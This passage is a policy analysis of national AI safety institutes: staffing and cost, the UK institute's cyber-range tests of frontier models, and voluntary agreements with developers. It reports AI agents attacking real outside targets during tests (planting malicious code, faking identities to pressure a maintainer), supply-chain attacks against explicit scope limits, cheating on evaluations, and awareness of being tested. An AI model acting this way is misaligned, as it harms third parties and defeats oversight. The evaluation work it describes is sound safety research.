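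Governments can pay more for a few people. City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000* reported that the British Ministry of Defence offered up to that amount for a head of AI. That is still less than OpenAI's minimum for the research post, and a ministry is unlikely to be able to pay a whole team as much as its chief. Employers other than AI developers also compete for these staff. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites figures from the SANS Institute, a cyber-security training company, that put pay for AI red-team specialists at up to $220,000.

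Some people accept the lower pay. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads AISI's red team, went to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team attacks the models of several rival companies and tells each of them what it found, which an employee of any one company could not do. AISI says it designed itself like a start-up within government, and its leaders include people who once led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Well-known researchers probably make it easier to hire others, so an institute that begins with a few little-known civil servants will find recruitment harder, even at the same pay.

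AISI also has an office in San Francisco, where it can meet developers in person and recruit people who do not want to leave the city. Other countries could open similar offices for work that involves no state secrets. However, local pay is high, and a foreign office does little to build skills at home. At least seven of the eight openings AISI listed in October 2026 were in London.

Secondments can fill some of the staffing gaps. An intelligence agency can lend a cyber specialist who already has a clearance, and a university can lend a chemist for a year, without either side having to match company pay. AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. But secondees leave just as they have learned the work, and developers already worry that intelligence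 agencies will exploit the flaws they find. Secondees from the AI companies would know the models best but could not credibly test their own employer's.

Other parts of the British government also want these specialists. The October 2026 budget included £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The budget also gave £70m to a centre that will look for weaknesses in national infrastructure. Britain plans to train more specialists at a new centre in Manchester, but they will not be ready in time to test next year's models.

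Australia has yet to explain who will staff its AI testing. Late in 2026 the government announced that its AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked for clear requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?", according to the society's magazine, Information Age. The society's members would benefit from formal requirements, but the question is still a good one, because a legal right to inspect a model is of little use to an institute without staff who can do the inspection.

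### Conflicts of interest

The people best qualified to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and is now also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Her background helps her understand how AI companies make decisions. It also means the public needs to know whether officials in her position still hold shares in a former employer, and who takes over when a decision concerns that company.

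Strict conflict-of-interest rules that exclude everyone with ties to AI developers will exclude many of the people who know how the models work. In the United States, Collin Burns lost his post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation over his ties to Anthropic. A more practical rule would require recruits to sell their shares and avoid working on their former employer's models for a year or two. On shares, governments should require at least as much as Anthropic requires of its outside evaluators.

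Testers' future job prospects may create a greater conflict of interest than their past jobs. A tester who could double her salary by moving to OpenAI has some reason not to displease the company. A waiting period before such a move would help, but it would also discourage applicants, so the institute would have to offer something in return, such as pay during that period.

Institutions can also have conflicts of interest. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, with £100m of public money and up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although the lab is separate from AISI and credits cost a company less than their face value, the British government will be testing the two companies' products while relying on their contributions to another project. It could limit the problem by publishing the terms of the credits and ensuring that the officials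 who negotiate them have no say over test results.

### How many testers are enough

A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. The minimum number of testers is

developers × releases a year × risk areas × staff-weeks per test ÷ weeks a year that each person can test.

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each release four important models a year, that the institute tests six risk areas, and that each area takes six staff-weeks per model. Testing would then take 5 × 4 × 6 × 6 = 720 staff-weeks a year. If each person can spend 40 weeks a year on testing, after holidays, training and illness, the institute would need 18 testers.

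That assumes the work arrives evenly, which it won't. At the July hearing, Maynard said that AISI had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Short windows increase the number of people an institute needs. If a developer allows two weeks for testing, an institute needs 18 people to cover six areas at six staff-weeks each. If another company's model arrives in the same two weeks, it needs 36.

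| Risk areas tested | Staff-weeks a year | Testers if work arrives evenly | Testers if two models arrive in the same fortnight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six | 720 | 18 | 36 |
| Two | 240 | 6 | 12 |
| One | 120 | 3 | 6 |

The six staff-weeks figure is the least certain input. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, so showing that a safeguard can fail may be quick. Measuring how much the model would help a competent attacker, or showing that it would help very little, takes longer. Reusing a test on the next model saves time. If reuse halves the work to three staff-weeks, all the numbers in the table halve, at least until newer models need a new test.

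The calculation also leaves out the people who maintain the software, secure the test environment, deal with developers and devise new tests. If those jobs take five people, an institute that tests one area needs at least eight staff, including three testers. One that tests six areas needs at least 23, including 18 testers. A small institute therefore spends proportionately more on overheads and gains more from borrowing software and sharing a secure building.

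AISI's budget gives a crude idea of the cost. Dividing £66m by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 per technical employee, which also covers other employees, research and running costs. At that rate, 12 testers would cost about £8m a year, close to the American centre's whole budget, and 36 would cost about £24m. A body that only tested models could probably spend less per tester, though it would lack AISI's economies of scale.

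### A narrow institute or a full-range one

An institute that tests for the full range of risks is less likely to miss one. An institute that tested only for biological risks would have had no findings relevant to the Medicare intrusion. Broad testing also helps when risks combine. The model behind that intrusion had both the skill and the willingness to break in, and a team that measures only hacking skill could miss the willingness.

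Spreading a small staff over every risk would be a mistake. Six testers with one area each can report on everything, but nobody can check a colleague's work, and one resignation stops work in a whole area. Resignations are likely when companies pay twice the public rate. The same six people could instead form two teams of three, which could train newcomers and keep working if a member left. If one member had to stand aside from testing a former employer's models, the other two could still do it.

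An institute with a narrow focus may also find it easier to get access. Davies says that companies respond to his team's findings by strengthening their systems, so they benefit from cooperating. A new institute is unlikely to match AISI in every area, but one that tests its own country's languages and systems can show developers failures they would not have found alone.

Cyber security is the best area for most host countries to start with. Many already employ people with the right skills and clearances, the systems at risk are local, and the testers can help repair the weaknesses they find. Biology is a weaker choice because the results differ little between countries and few specialists can judge them. A country without a strong biosecurity laboratory would do better to rely on an ally's tests. A sensible second area would be testing how well safeguards work in the country's own languages,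 which needs fluent speakers and comparatively little computing.

Such an institute would still need two or three generalists to follow the risks it does not test. They would read foreign test reports critically, notice what the testers left out, and tell ministers when a problem had become serious enough to justify a new team. A country that can commit roughly £24m a year for the long term could reasonably attempt to test the full range of risks. An institute funded by a two-year grant would probably lose its testers to the companies soon after training them.

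## What national testers have found in foreign models

Most of the public evidence about what a host country can learn from testing comes from Britain. In 2026, AISI published results for the strongest American models, mainly on hacking, with enough detail to show how the tests work and how much readers can safely conclude from them.

### One test from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings on the model's hacking ability the same month.

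AISI began tracking the hacking ability of AI models in 2023, at first by questioning chatbots and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such challenges are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. Someone attacking a company has to combine dozens of steps across several machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the sequence. AISI therefore wanted to know whether a model could carry out a whole attack without human help.

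For this it used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The builders planted the weaknesses an attacker needs, and the model starts with access to the network.

To interpret a score, testers need to know how hard the task is for people. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack. This estimate is only a rough guide to difficulty, and it doesn't predict how long a model will take. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved another AISI task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, although a human expert might have needed about 12 hours.

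AISI then ran the model ten times, because a language model's choices vary between attempts and one success might be luck. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit, so a failed run shows only that the model did not finish within it. AISI has since reported that raising such limits also changes how fast AI seems to be progressing.

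Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten runs. AISI also counted the steps completed in each run, since a model that stops at step 30 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 3. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Scores can mislead, so testers also check the transcripts. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Testers also need to check successes, because models can cheat. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. For example, a model might come across the answer in a file that the testers forgot to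 remove, and automatic scoring would count this as a pass.

An institute also has to report to the developer, ideally early enough for the company to fix anything dangerous before the findings are published. AISI's account of the Mythos Preview test leaves out what the institute told Anthropic and when, but it does describe the test's weaknesses. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

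### Better models and a harder range

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

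By then AISI was running out of tests that were hard enough. In February, it had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than that trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

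It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a route through it, so the models had to find their own way to administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

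On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

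The result does not show that these models can break into any well-protected company. A setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The range had automated protection but no security team watching it, and one standard Windows defence was off. The network was small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use. However, AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. The advance since April is still considerable, because The Last Ones had few defences and Mythos Preview failed there more often than it succeeded.

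Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work on the range. Once a smaller institute has a good range, it can therefore afford to run a model on it many times.

### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview appears to have become twice as good at The Last Ones between April and May, but with only ten runs of each version, chance could account for much of the difference. Testers express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For *k* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *k*/*n*, one standard method (Wilson's) gives

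(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

For three successes in ten, this comes to 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For six in ten, it is about 31 to 83 per cent. Both versions could therefore have the same true success rate, such as 45 per cent.

Intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is better. The two versions had nine successes in 20 runs combined. Splitting those nine successes at random between two groups of ten runs would produce a difference of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time, so the scores of three and six are weak evidence that the model improved. Cooling Tower provides better evidence, since the newer version completed it three times and no earlier model had completed it.

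| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones: 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |
| Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, May: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

If a failure has a true rate of *p* in each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After ten runs without the failure, its true rate could therefore still be as high as about 30 per cent. It takes about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

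This uncertainty often matters little for hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra might really fail Zero Energy one time in four, but an attacker who succeeds three times in four is still dangerous. The uncertainty matters far more for rare misbehaviour, such as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. If a developer runs a model a million times in training and it attacks outside systems once in every thousand runs, there will be about a thousand attacks. An institute would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to show that the rate was below one in a thousand. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $500,000, so tests for rare behaviour need to be much shorter than Zero Energy. Institutes can also save money by adding runs only where a result is still uncertain, and the AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that does this.

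### Attacks on targets outside the test

AISI made its most worrying finding of the year by accident. In July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old range with a new one. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour.

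AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

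These actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent. They occurred in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, or 3 per cent, with an interval of about 1 to 15 per cent. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent had left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used, so an earlier run may have led to the actions in some of the nine. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs between them, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, so any of the five could still have a true rate of around 30 per cent.

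AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go outside the permitted area to solve the task. AISI had also not told the agents what they could and could not do with their internet access, which OpenAI mentioned in its own account. These mistakes don't explain every case, since an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not establish when, or how fully, the agent understood that its targets were real. But as in the Medicare case, nobody had told the model to attack an outsider.

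AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned a review by METR. A new institute would benefit from having all these controls before its first test with internet access.

The accident also led AISI to design a better test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so the tested model could not reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model was given a hacking exercise but sometimes attacked software outside it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent,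 and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that produces both 29.2 and 6.3 per cent is 48, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. The confidence intervals would then be about 18 to 43 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent, so the difference would probably be real. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but with 48 runs its true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, about the rate AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol.

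Some details of the test make the behaviour harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra often asked permission before it attacked and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person might have refused, which might have prevented some of the attacks. However, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

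OpenAI reached a different overall conclusion from its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI was describing its tests as a whole, while AISI looked closely at one situation in which earlier models had gone wrong. A customer who read only OpenAI's summary would not have learned that the newer model was worse in that situation. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

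### Few results from other host countries

Few other host countries have published comparable reports. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have institutes, but none has published as many tests of named frontier models as Britain, or described them in as much detail. Some of their work appears in joint exercises. In one, published in 2025, Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and treated the scores of the two models tested as secondary.

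AISI's reports give Japan or Kenya useful evidence of what a model can do to a typical company network, but little information about local languages and public systems.

In July, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes 95 per cent intervals on its chart of how often each model could turn a known weakness into a working attack. Other institutes could usefully do the same, since the intervals let readers see at once which differences are too small to matter.

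In a separate study, the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. A British warning about a closed American model is therefore also an early warning about models that anyone will be able to download. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC expects open models to become about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra during 2027.

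### Whether developers acted on the findings

The clearest documented case of a repair comes from the home country's tester. In July 2025, the American centre worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre found two previously unknown weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the work as an example of outside testers helping the company find and fix vulnerabilities.

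OpenAI also says its joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse has made its products safer. Both sides benefit from saying their cooperation works, but a government that finds a specific flaw in a safeguard does seem able to get it fixed. The institute says it has also tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models. This work could help with cases like Medicare.

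The evidence that government tests affect release dates is much weaker. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked it after release, so its findings led to fixes in a product already in use. GPT-6 Astra is a better test of a host country's influence. AISI examined it before release and found a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks than in its predecessors. OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September and went ahead with the release. The company may have changed its safeguards in response to AISI's results, but there is no public record that the results delayed the launch.

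OpenAI restricted the model's hacking abilities after rating its cyber risk "Critical", the company's highest level. OpenAI attributes that rating to its own investigation, in which the model broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. AISI's results may also have influenced the decision, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much.

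A host government can act on test results even if the developer does not. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also advised them to fix known weaknesses within hours and to disconnect from the internet any systems they cannot monitor or update. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The NCSC did not need OpenAI's consent to give this advice. A country with little influence over release decisions may benefit most from using tests to prepare its own hospitals and ministries.

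### Time, test awareness and publication

Short testing windows become a bigger problem as tasks get longer. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, a tester with two weeks could complete only seven runs in sequence. AISI can run several copies of a range at once, but somebody still has to check the transcripts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even if much of that was the model rereading earlier text, testers need software to find the passages that matter. An interim result, such as those AISI had for two Claude models in July, may be enough to reveal a serious danger, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

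A model may also detect that it is being tested. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent inside a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. AISI reported that, despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September findings on GPT-6 Astra.

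A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave better, but it may also attack freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt. The July incident is valuable evidence because the targets were real, though the model may have thought they were fictional. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation. The evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

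Readers also can't tell how complete the public record is. AISI did not say whether the developers could ask for changes before publication, either in its Mythos Preview report or in its account of the July incident. It has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, OpenAI and itself, so it evidently has some independence. But it relies on the companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to be tactful, and outsiders don't know how many tests it has left unpublished. AISI's findings can also arrive too late to help. Its report on GPT-6 Astra appeared on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI's system card, so a foreign ministry deciding in early September whether to use the model could not have considered it.

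### The tested model and the released product

AISI switched off some or all of the cyber safeguards in the tests that produced its most striking results, including the July runs, the September simulations and Zero Energy. OpenAI designed the disabled safeguards to block the kind of attack that GPT-6 Astra carried out in simulation. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the public version would attack somebody during a hacking exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a similar warning about the results on the Zero Energy range.

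The results are more directly relevant to models in internal use, like the one in the Medicare case. A ministry choosing software needs a different test, with the safeguards on and the model connected to the kind of system the ministry uses. An institute that can do only one set of test runs has to decide whom it is advising. If it is advising a hospital that is about to give an AI agent access to its records, the institute should test the product the hospital will use, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model or its filters.

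## Voluntary agreements between governments and foreign developers

AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before its release only because OpenAI agreed. Governments and developers usually record such cooperation in a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what each side intends to do but normally creates no legal obligations. Japan calls these memoranda of cooperation.

Ignoring a memorandum usually has no legal consequences. Courts in common-law countries such as Australia and Britain look beyond a document's title and consider whether the parties meant to bind themselves, but the parties usually state their intent in the text. Australia's 2026 memorandum with Anthropic is, by its own terms, a statement of intent that "is not intended to have legal effect". Either side is free to stop cooperating. If Anthropic did so, Australia could not ask a court for damages or for access to a model, but it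 could complain in public, invite the company to a parliamentary hearing, or stop cooperating in return.

### What Australia and Anthropic signed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Australian industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2026. Anthropic dated its announcement 31 March, presumably because of the time difference. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) has five numbered parts. The first sets out shared aims and ends with a statement that the parties "intend to cooperate" in the ways that follow, so the later clauses are only intentions unless their own wording is firmer.

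| Subject and clause | What the signed text provides | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Australian law (1.3) | Anthropic "is committed to upholding" Australia's laws and values | Firm wording, though the law applies anyway |
| Findings on capabilities and risks (2.1) | Technical exchanges with safety bodies, including the AI Safety Institute | Intention |
| Joint evaluations | No clause | None |
| Research (2.2) | Anthropic will "explore opportunities" to work with Australian researchers, including on AI safety | Topic for discussion |
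| Sydney office (2.2) | Anthropic will explore expanding its presence in Australia; no mention of Sydney | Topic for discussion |
| Economic data (3.1) | Use of Anthropic's data to study productivity and social effects | Intention; no promise to hand over data |
| Energy (3.2) | Anthropic "welcomes opportunities" to discuss planning | Topic for discussion |
| Data centres (3.3) | Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations | Firm promise |
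| Infrastructure needs (4.1) | Forecasting what AI development will require in the region | Intention |
| Start-ups and skills (5.1, 5.2) | Anthropic will support workers' skills and intends to give local industry and researchers some access to its infrastructure | Firm but vague on skills; otherwise intention |
| Public service (5.3) | Both sides will explore uses of AI in government | Topic for discussion |

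The memorandum's firmest specific promise concerns data centres. It does not specify testing dates, model versions or levels of access, and it has no expiry date. Clause 2.1, the main safety clause, is so general that one meeting a year would arguably satisfy it.

Anthropic promised more in its own announcement than the Australian Government described in its summary. The company said it would share its findings on capabilities and risks, take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and share data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. It also announced A$3 million in credits for four research institutions and said it was preparing to open a Sydney office. The government's more cautious summary mentions work with the AI Safety Institute on technical exchanges and emerging risks. An official who wanted to hold Anthropic to joint evaluations would therefore have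 to cite a statement that the company wrote alone. The government also calls arrangements of this kind "high-level, non-legally-binding".

The memorandum's limits became clear within a week. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that, after announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic briefed Australian agencies but did not give them the model. The American and British governments already had it. Australian security agencies and infrastructure companies did not get access until June, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws with the model, to 15 more countries. This did not breach the memorandum, since a briefing is a technical exchange.

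Australia was not well placed to test the model in April either. On 25 May, nearly eight weeks after the signing, the Australian Government described its AI Safety Institute as "currently being established". The Australian Signals Directorate might still have used early access.

### How other agreements compare

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published memoranda with three developers. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for continued research with AISI but has no clause on access to models. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still, listing things the cooperation "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information.

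The agreement with Google DeepMind is the strongest on access. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not specify whether access begins before release, how long AISI may test, or whether AISI gets a version with reduced safeguards. AISI also gets this access as part of joint research, which might not include a full test of every new model. Although DeepMind is based in London, the other party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

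The Asian agreements are mostly about methods. Japan AISI's notice *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information on how companies evaluate their models. Its notice *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes an exchange of views on evaluation and cyber security.

South Korea's agreements of June 2026 are more specific about what to test. The science ministry's memorandum with Anthropic covers the risk of misuse in the Korean language and red-teaming of AI agents, as DigitalToday reported. The country's AI safety institute signed a separate memorandum with OpenAI to jointly develop an assessment framework suited to Korean language and society, according to The Korea Times (2026).

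Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic on 14 October. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that it includes a pledge of technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models.

The entries below for Japan, South Korea and Singapore come from official summaries and news reports, and those for Britain come from the full texts. A dash means that the source mentions no such term.

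| Agreement | Information and research | Joint testing or access | Economic data | Office or infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges; may explore research | — | Joint study of AI's effects | May expand presence; will follow data-centre expectations |
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI | — | May draw on Economic Index | May discuss infrastructure |
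| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | May start an information-sharing programme | — | — | May join government-backed AI Growth Zones |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Joint research; exchange on capabilities and signs of faster progress | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Exchange covers economic effects | Support for automated laboratories |
| Japan–Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of evaluation methods | — | — | — |
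| Japan–OpenAI, May 2026 | Exchange of views on evaluation and cyber security | — | — | — |
| South Korea–Anthropic, June 2026 | Sharing of information on cyber threats | Cooperation on testing models and agents | — | Seoul office announced alongside |
| South Korea–OpenAI, June 2026 | Exchange of methods and technical information | Joint work on an evaluation framework | — | — |
| Singapore–Anthropic, October 2026 | Technical exchanges | No priority access to unreleased models | — | Announced at office opening |

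The published wording of these agreements is a poor guide to what happens in practice. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic does not promise access, but AISI was testing Mythos Preview when most governments could not use it. Anthropic lists Japan among the countries where early access has helped governments, but the Japanese notice mentions only an exchange of methods. The practical terms are probably in other documents or in informal understandings between staff. That may work well for the testers, but a parliament that reads only the memorandum cannot tell what its government has secured.

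### Whether developers kept their promises

Around Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, the leading developers agreed to let the new British institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* cites Politico's reporting that, by the following spring, three of the four major developers had not provided the agreed access to their latest models. The institute's first results, published in May 2024, covered five models that were already public, which it did not name.

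Access later became more regular, and by 2026 it included pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) states that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since November 2023 on testing the company's most capable models, but does not say how many of those tests came before release.

Companies' promises were no more binding in 2026 than in 2023, so legal obligation cannot explain the improvement. The British AI minister says companies cooperate because AISI is good at testing, which fits the institute's growth from just over 30 staff in London in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff. Developers also had more reason to want outside tests as their models became more dangerous. The public record does not show whether AISI's skill or the developers' own interest mattered more.

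The access also proved easy to interrupt. In September, Kelly relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). By 12 October, the American government had reportedly dropped its request that developers withhold them from AISI (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

### The case for voluntary arrangements

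The clearest advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic in April 2026, while its AI safety legislation will not be ready before 2027. A memorandum is also easy to change as testing methods develop. AISI went from questioning chatbots to building simulated company networks within about three years, and a law written in 2023 might have required tests that were no longer very useful.

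Voluntary cooperation may also make companies more candid. A developer that expects to be fined for what testers find has reason to hand over only what the law requires. Under the current voluntary agreements, developers have let AISI test models with some safeguards switched off, even though the results can be embarrassing. However, banks show their supervisors confidential records even though they face legal penalties, so candour does not depend entirely on cooperation being voluntary.

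The argument that voluntary agreements bring technical help seems stronger. A law can compel a company to provide a model, but it is much harder to compel its best researchers to help an institute design a good test. Isaac and Larter describe work by Google DeepMind and AISI, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on monitoring a model's written reasoning. A small institute would struggle to do that research alone. Reuters reported in May 2026 (*Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*) that Microsoft had also signed an agreement with AISI, similar to its American one on testing for unexpected behaviour.

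### The case against

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in May 2024 that a testing regime is "only meaningful" if the law gives someone power to approve models before they reach the market. In the passages that Computer Weekly quotes, it complains that AISI could not stop a release or attach conditions to it, and that needing companies' consent led to tests designed to suit companies better than the public.

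The first complaint is correct, but British organisations can still use the findings to protect themselves. AISI's 2026 reports weaken the second complaint, since they cover tests of whether a model attacks outsiders, which do little to serve the developer's commercial interests. Refusal remains a problem, because a company that expects a bad result can decline testing, and an institute can publish only the tests it gets to run.

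The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* discusses access to advanced AI generally and argues that Australia's reliance on negotiated access is "a risk, not a strategy" in the most critical areas. That reliance is harder to avoid when testing AI than when using it. A government can sometimes use a different model, but if its hospitals rely on a particular closed model, its testers need access to that one.

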